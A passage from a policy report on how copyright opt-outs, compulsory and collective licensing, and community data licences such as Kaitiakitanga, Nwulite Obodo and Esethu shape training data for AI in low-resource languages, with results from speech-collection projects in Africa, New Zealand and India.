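| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.1 | 62.3 | 82.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.7 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

The small Apertus model beat Meta's Llama of the same size on all four tests, so respecting refusals did not prevent it from competing. The large Apertus model lost to the large Llama on all four, including the test about Switzerland. The missing pages may be part of the reason, but the models also differ in design and in the rest of their data. Nobody has published a version of Apertus trained with those pages included.

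The comparison with OLMo-2-7B shows that training on more languages does not necessarily make a model better at questions about culture. OLMo's developers did not aim for a multilingual model, and it did far worse than Apertus-8B on INCLUDE, which has exam questions in many languages. Yet it beat Apertus-8B by 14 points on CulturalBench, which is in English. Training on text in 1,811 languages evidently helped Apertus answer questions in those languages more than it helped with cultural questions in English.

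Respecting opt-outs also removed a larger share of the English data than of the data in other languages, where the losses were mainly in well-resourced European languages. Opt-outs on this scale therefore seem to shift a corpus slightly away from the dominant languages, which is the opposite of what the argument for free access implies.

The lack of an opt-out does not mean speakers of smaller languages were content to have their pages used. The National Writers Union told the Copyright Office that technical opt-outs can be out of reach for people unfamiliar with digital technology. A website's operator controls its robots.txt, so a poet who posts on somebody else's platform cannot use it to refuse. Apertus's developers paid nobody for the pages they kept, so the project is evidence about permission but not payment.

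Some developers go further and use only material that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The French company Pleias assembled Common Corpus, which has about two trillion tokens of such text. Much of it comes from old books and newspapers that libraries have digitised, as one would expect from Levendowski's argument. The legal-technology company 273 Ventures built another corpus of more than two trillion tokens with clear permission, which it describes, in a passage cited by the Copyright Office, as legal, financial and general text. Two trillion tokens is enough to train a useful model, but an archive of court filings or nineteenth-century newspapers contains little about how people in Lagos or Manila live today.

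### Guaranteed access with compulsory payment

A government can try to combine the two approaches by letting developers use every work and making them pay. Under a compulsory licence, the law permits the use without the owner's consent and sets either the payment or a procedure for deciding it. Owners then cannot refuse, so developers have no legal reason to prefer old or easily licensed material.

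Few of the people who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office wanted compulsory licensing. Technology companies said that training was fair use and should cost nothing, while copyright owners wanted to choose their customers and prices. The Office also advised against it, saying that fixed rates are slow to set and hard to undo once an industry depends on them. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

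The Office found that voluntary licensing may work where there are few copyright owners or where owners can license valuable material in bulk, as with popular music and stock photographs, but said that practical problems remain in many other areas. It declined to predict the outcome of particular fair use cases, but considered research uses more likely to qualify than commercial copying on a vast scale to produce works that compete with the originals.

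The Office suggests extended collective licensing for any kinds of work where the market fails. Under such a scheme, an organisation that represents many owners of one kind of work negotiates a licence for all works of that kind, and owners who object can opt out. The licence would cover writers whom a developer could never find. But the organisation usually has to show that it already represents a substantial number of the owners, which would be difficult in the languages and subcultures that CCIA described. Spain's government proposed such a system for AI training in November 2024 but withdrew the plan in early 2025.

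India's proposal is closer to a compulsory licence. In December 2025, *One Nation One License One Payment*, a paper by a government committee, proposed that developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and that owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed body, and a central organisation would collect the money to be distributed to owners. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, disagreed and wanted an exception allowing training without payment.

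The plan would give developers equal legal access to a Hindi newspaper and a small Kannada magazine, without negotiating separately for each. Charging a share of revenue would also spare new companies a large bill before they had any customers. But the plan covers existing works, so it would not by itself produce more text in languages where little has been published. If the central organisation divided the money by volume, publishers in the largest languages would receive most of it. The plan would also deny communities the power to refuse the use of their works, which many Indigenous advocates consider more important than payment.

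In October 2025, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy works for computer analysis without permission. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had raised the idea two months earlier. The government instead asked a group of copyright and technology representatives to consider a system of paid collective licences. Australian copyright owners, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists, therefore keep the right to refuse copying that takes place in Australia. The decision protects them less when a developer copies their work and trains its model in another country.

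## Projects in which communities license or are paid for their data

A few communities already set the terms on which others may use recordings of their language, and several projects pay people to make new recordings. Their results are a small practical test of the case for licensing. Most of these projects collect speech, partly because many low-resource languages have strong oral traditions and little writing online.

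### From principles to licences

Many advocates of community control start from the CARE principles for Indigenous data. Collective benefit means that the whole community should gain when others use its data. Authority to control means that the community decides who may use the data and for what. Responsibility means that users must account to the community for what they do, and ethics means that the rights and wellbeing of the community's people come first. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, endorse these principles and reject the assumption that a large enough corpus will eventually contain all the cultural knowledge a model needs. They point out that much Indigenous knowledge exists online only in limited forms written by outsiders.

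A licence can turn such principles into binding terms. An open licence gives everyone the same permission in advance. The Creative Commons licence CC BY, for example, lets anyone copy and sell a dataset if they credit its makers. A community licence sets different terms for different users or makes them ask first. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains the reason for this approach using the example of a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company. Both can use openly licensed data on the same terms, but the company has the computers and staff to build a product first, and may take the market before any local firm can.

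The table compares three community licences. It draws partly on a legal comparison by Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*.

| | Kaitiakitanga (Māori) | Nwulite Obodo (African languages) | Esethu (isiXhosa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Te Hiku Media, as guardian of the data | The dataset's provider | The dataset's co-owners |
| Who pays | Commercial users, on terms they negotiate | Users in high-income countries | Non-African companies |
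| Who is exempt | Nobody automatically | Users in all other countries | African companies and all non-commercial users |
| How the benefit returns | By agreement | As money, computing power, training or joint work | As money for more African-language data |

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wrote the *Kaitiakitanga* ("guardianship") licence for its own recordings and software. It promises people who record themselves in its app that it will use their voices only in keeping with Māori values and to revive the language. The version of the licence for its transcription tool forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Requests from Indigenous communities get priority, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*.

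The Nwulite Obodo licence requires users in countries the World Bank classes as high-income to provide whatever benefit the dataset's provider specifies before they use the data. Everyone else can use the data on terms much like those of an open licence. Oddly, this exempts users in China, home to several of the largest AI companies. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that helped draft the licence, describes a limit on the markets where people may use the data commercially, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use. Uncertainty about commercial use could itself deter companies from using the data.

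The Esethu licence counts a company as African if it is headquartered in Africa or majority-owned by Africans. The dataset's owners must spend all the licence fees on new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language. However, speakers permanently assign their recordings to the dataset's creators. They can use privacy law to request corrections or limits on use, but they do not set the price or choose the customers. A "community licence" can therefore be one that a small organisation controls on a community's behalf.

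### Te Hiku's speech recognition

In 2018 few computers could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language, because developers lacked recordings with matching text. In *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) describe how Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days and used it to build the first speech recogniser for the language. They credit this to community and trust. Te Hiku refused corporate offers to buy its recordings, and much of the money for its later work came from the state. According to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, a New Zealand ministry funds Te Hiku's seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build similar tools.

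Te Hiku's later model transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose software Te Hiku used. Te Ao Māori News reported in *Peter Lucas Jones joins Zuckerberg Google CEO in Time100 AI list* (2024) that the model was more accurate than similar ones from large international companies.

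That lead may not have lasted. Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate,

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken,

or by the same calculation with characters. *BuzzASR* (2026) gives error rates on Māori of 17.2 percent for OpenAI's Whisper, 9.0 percent for Meta's MMS and 7.8 percent for the largest model from *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a Meta project covering more than 1,600 languages. These are probably character error rates, which are much lower than word error rates because one wrong letter spoils a whole word. On isiXhosa recordings, for instance, Rajab and colleagues found that MMS got 6.6 percent of characters wrong but 35.6 percent of words. If Te Hiku's 92 percent refers to words, its 2024 model may still be well ahead. If it refers to characters, a general model has caught up. The test recordings probably differed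 too, so only a test of both models on the same recordings could settle the matter.

Neither score measures whether a model understands Māori culture. A recogniser can transcribe a speech of welcome perfectly without any information about when people give one, but it can help turn spoken knowledge into text. Te Hiku has about thirty years of archive recordings, and Mahelona and Jones use their recogniser to speed up the transcription of native speakers. A language model trained on those transcripts might learn things that a web crawl would not supply, but Te Hiku would have to permit the training.

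### Ten hours of isiXhosa

Rajab and colleagues tested the Esethu licence on a new corpus of isiXhosa, which about 8 million South Africans speak as a first language. Eight people recorded ten hours of themselves reading articles from a government magazine and received what the paper calls a fair market rate. Some speakers read numbers aloud in English, as many people do in conversation, and the team asked them to use isiXhosa instead. Using the isiXhosa numbers preserves words that may be falling out of use, but it makes the recordings less like everyday speech.

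The team then trained MMS further on nearly eight hours of the recordings. The model's word error rate fell from 35.6 to 31.0 percent on 40 minutes of speech by two other people. Training for half as long or 50 percent longer also helped, but less. So a small amount of commissioned speech improved a model that already covered more than a thousand languages. But the size of the improvement could be quite different for other voices, since the test included only two speakers.

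The economic claim behind the licence is that fees will pay for further recordings. Rajab and colleagues project that the corpus could grow from 10 to 893 hours in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1 percent of the cost of creating the original dataset and grows by 20 percent each quarter. Under those assumptions, the year's revenue would be

3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + 1.2³) = 16 percent of the original cost.

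At the same cost per hour, that would buy fewer than two more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would require far more revenue or much cheaper recording. The projection also depends on non-African companies wanting to pay for the data.

### African Next Voices

A large grant from the Gates Foundation funds African Next Voices, in which separate teams collect speech in their own countries. By 2026 the teams had gathered more than 9,000 hours, according to *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a test of speech recognition in African languages.

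In *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) describe about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 speakers of five Kenyan languages. They considered using the platform of Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people to produce data, but built their own app because existing platforms were hard to adapt. They paid about $16 per validated hour. An hour of validated reading took 800 to 1,000 sentences, and people read about 350 sentences per hour of raw audio, so a reader would earn roughly $5.60 to $7 per hour of recording, not counting time spent setting up or repeating sentences. Three quarters of the corpus is spontaneous speech, and the calculation could differ for that.

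Paying participants was difficult because many did not want to give their identity and telephone numbers, and some expected cash as soon as they had finished. The app failed on some older, cheaper phones, which excluded part of the population. Respected local people helped recruit speakers, but the team still had trouble finding enough people aged 50 or over and, in some areas, enough women.

The South African branch also collected about 3,000 hours, from speakers of seven languages. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) reports that pay varied by language. Local teams wrote questions on subjects such as health, farming and culture directly in each language instead of translating them from English. But in three of the seven languages, nobody aged 60 or over contributed a recording. Older people often know customs and expressions that younger people do not, so even a large paid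 corpus can miss much of a community's knowledge.

Further training on the new recordings cut the word error rate of a version of Whisper, a speech recognition model, from 223 percent to 13 percent in Setswana. The initial rate exceeded 100 percent because the model added many words that nobody had said. The table shows how the rate changed with the number of hours of recordings in four of the languages.

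| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 39.6% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| isiZulu | 31.7% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| Xitsonga | 24.6% | 17.4% | 12.7% |
| Tshivenda | 17.6% | 13.9% | 14.0% |

In most of these languages, the first 100 extra hours helped far more than the next 100. Each model went through its recordings once, so models with more hours also received more training. The Tshivenda training set contains only about 215 hours, which may partly explain its flat result at the end.

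Marivate and colleagues also compared their corpus with NCHLT, an older South African corpus of people reading aloud. A model trained on the new corpus had an error rate of 24 percent on recordings from that corpus and 29 percent on NCHLT recordings. A model trained on NCHLT had an error rate of 14 percent on NCHLT recordings and 71 percent on the new ones. The new corpus's greater variety probably helped, but its model was also trained on far more speech, because both models processed the same number of clips and the new corpus's clips were about five times as long. When the team cut the corpora to about six hours per language, the new one had no clear advantage, though each model was apparently tested on recordings from its own corpus.

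A general model may now benefit from the same recordings. *Omnilingual ASR* lists African Next Voices among the partner projects that created speech data, and its largest model had an error rate of 7.3 percent in Dholuo, a Kenyan language, compared with 34.3 percent for Whisper. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the project. The South African data has a CC BY licence, so Meta, which helped fund that branch, can use it without paying the speakers again. Paid collection can therefore make a global model more diverse even when the community keeps no control over the data.

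Whoever commissions the data also shapes what it covers. Farming and food make up 40 percent of the Kenyan corpus because they are important uses for speech technology there. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes a project that collected 423 hours of Bambara speech from Mali. The team limited the range of accents to make training easier, and most speakers came from around the capital. Security and cultural constraints prevented a balance of men and women. A recogniser trained on this data may work less well for people elsewhere in the country.

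### What volunteers produce

Unpaid work can also produce a broad dataset. Cohere organised about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries to write and correct examples for Aya, the fine-tuning dataset that stood out for its cultural content in Sahu and colleagues' audit. They produced roughly 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. Of these projects, Aya is the most relevant to what a chatbot knows about a culture, because its contributors wrote about their own lives and countries instead of reading sentences aloud.

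Volunteer speech collection has had very uneven results. Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project that collects recordings from the public, had nine hours from 28 people in six South African languages, according to Marivate and colleagues. Yet Wanzare and colleagues put its collection in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, at more than 1,183 validated hours. Volunteers can evidently produce a large corpus without payment, though they need free time, a suitable device and usually someone to organise them.

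None of these comparisons isolates the effect of payment. A fair test would collect the same number of hours or examples from paid people, volunteers and the web, train the same model on each set, and test each version on cultural questions. Nobody appears to have done this. Comparing Aya with African Next Voices is not a substitute, because Aya contains written prompts and African Next Voices contains speech. Published projects are also mostly those that finished, since a team that lost its funding or found that few people wanted to take part would be less likely to write a paper.

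### What data workers say about pay and control

In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) studied a project whose contributors supplied cultural knowledge as well as labour. Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India, builds datasets that help software detect online abuse. One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. For another, 23 people joined workshops to write 2,000 Hindi prompts that test whether AI models respond safely to hate and sexual violence. The lead researcher worked with Tattle for eight months and interviewed 12 contributors and staff.

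The contributors changed what the datasets measured. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex workers, so they proposed a new label for insults about a person's profession. They also wanted the test to address "sexual violence" instead of the narrower "sex-related crimes". A developer who hired people only to apply ready-made labels would probably have missed both points. The study did not test whether the data improved a model.

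Tattle paid workshop participants 1,200 rupees an hour, about $13.50, which was around ten times the industry rate. Because fewer people took part than it had budgeted for, it later shared out the remaining money, adding 932 rupees per workshop. If all 23 people had attended all six workshops, their pay would have come to about $2 per prompt. That figure excludes the cost of the staff who ran the workshops and of the counselling Tattle offered because the material was distressing. Funders considered this approach expensive, and Tattle expected difficulty paying for a larger dataset this way.

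Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the purpose of the work. An assistant professor compared the money to "a gift or a prize" but recognised that people without a salary might feel differently. One past contributor turned down the project because the pay was too low. Many participants were journalists, academics or social workers, so their views may not be typical of people who label data for a living. A 2025 review found that only 4 of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage.

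Contributors were less interested in controlling the data than advocates of community licences might expect. Most thought that Tattle should decide whether social media companies could use it. If free access would help protect women and minorities, some were willing to grant it to companies that had long neglected them. One said this was unfair but "the reality that we've always lived in". Only one contributor pressed for more independence and control. An organisation therefore cannot assume that contributors share its priorities, though this lack of interest in control may not hold for communities generally, since the participants had more urgent problems than data policy.

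### Who speaks for a community

A community licence has to give someone the authority to grant or refuse permission. By April 2026, the only dataset with a Nwulite Obodo licence was DhoNam, a corpus of Dholuo speech. The people who helped create it chose the licence in workshops, but Dholuo has more than 4 million speakers. Melissa Omino, one of the lawyers who designed the licence, distinguishes the communities that keep a language alive from those that make datasets, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds linguists, owners of traditional knowledge and people who post online to the groups that may have a stake. Paying whoever recorded a sentence does not necessarily benefit the people who taught them the language.

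Māori people do not all favour the same licence terms either. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data, argues that discussions of Māori data have ignored traditional models of ownership, and proposes five new licences based on the one created by the broadcaster Te Hiku. A New Zealand government laboratory has, with Te Hiku's permission, made the original licence its default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

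Supporters can reply that open licences don't solve this problem, because someone still decides to release the data, and that decision is harder to reverse. Separate licences for separate groups would let people disagree, and the Esethu licence arose partly because Lelapa AI, an African research company, wanted to favour Africa rather than all developing countries. But having more licences makes it harder for developers to combine datasets.

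The question of who represents a group is especially important for images, because the people in them are recognisable. For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues worked with three organisations representing people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each organisation assembled 400 photographs to improve how AI models portray its members and adapted a Creative Commons licence, with the option to limit use in particular industries or require respectful portrayal. One project leader at each organisation made the final decisions about its dataset, and two of the three belonged to the group they represented. The study examined how the organisations experienced writing a licence but did not test whether the photographs improved a model's images.

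### Refusal, enforcement and open science

Some material should not enter a training corpus on any terms. A community may restrict a ceremony to certain people, for example. Choksi and colleagues describe harms that make others wary of sharing even ordinary photographs, such as AI-generated influencers with Down syndrome who advertise sexual content. No fee would make such uses acceptable, so communities that control their data must also be able to refuse to share it.

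In other cases, a better licence could make more data available. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that created more than 5,000 translated sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo. Its makers never released them because they could not find an African licence that would benefit the people who had contributed. An open licence would have given developers more data only if the contributors had agreed to it.

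Enforcement is harder, because once someone has copied a dataset, its owner may never find out which models were trained on it. Azin and colleagues report that a project on dictionaries of Algonquian languages, which are Indigenous to North America, demanded the deletion of data that others had taken for AI repositories. But deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Tarkowski considers it an open question what communities can do if a company breaks the Nwulite Obodo licence. Making users apply for access helps identify them in advance, and requiring them to provide the agreed benefit before they use the data avoids having to pursue them for it later. Neither measure stops a user from passing on a copy illegally, though, and a small organisation may be unable to afford a lawsuit abroad.

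Small payments are a problem here too, because someone has to negotiate with each user, check how they use the data and decide how to spend the money. This is partly why the Nwulite Obodo licence accepts benefits other than cash. A few months of computing time could be worth more to a university in Kisumu than its share of a modest fee, and would help local researchers build their own models.

The last objection comes from supporters of open science, who encourage researchers to publish data that anyone can check and reuse. Tarkowski reports that advocates of openness resisted the Nwulite Obodo licence because they feared it would close off shared resources. Funders in Africa often require the most permissive terms. Rajab and colleagues note that adapted versions of data under the licence must stay in developing countries, so a Kenyan researcher who corrected the transcripts probably could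 not post them on a site open to everyone.

Omino replies that the communities she consulted are willing to share but that the present form of openness is "actually harming them". Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist, is an author of the Esethu paper, but his team chose CC BY for the 3,000 hours of recordings in *Swivuriso* so that researchers anywhere could use them. The team acknowledges that standard licences can undermine community ownership, and it added a statement asking users not to clone the speakers' voices. CC BY permits any use with credit, so compliance with that request depends largely on users' goodwill.
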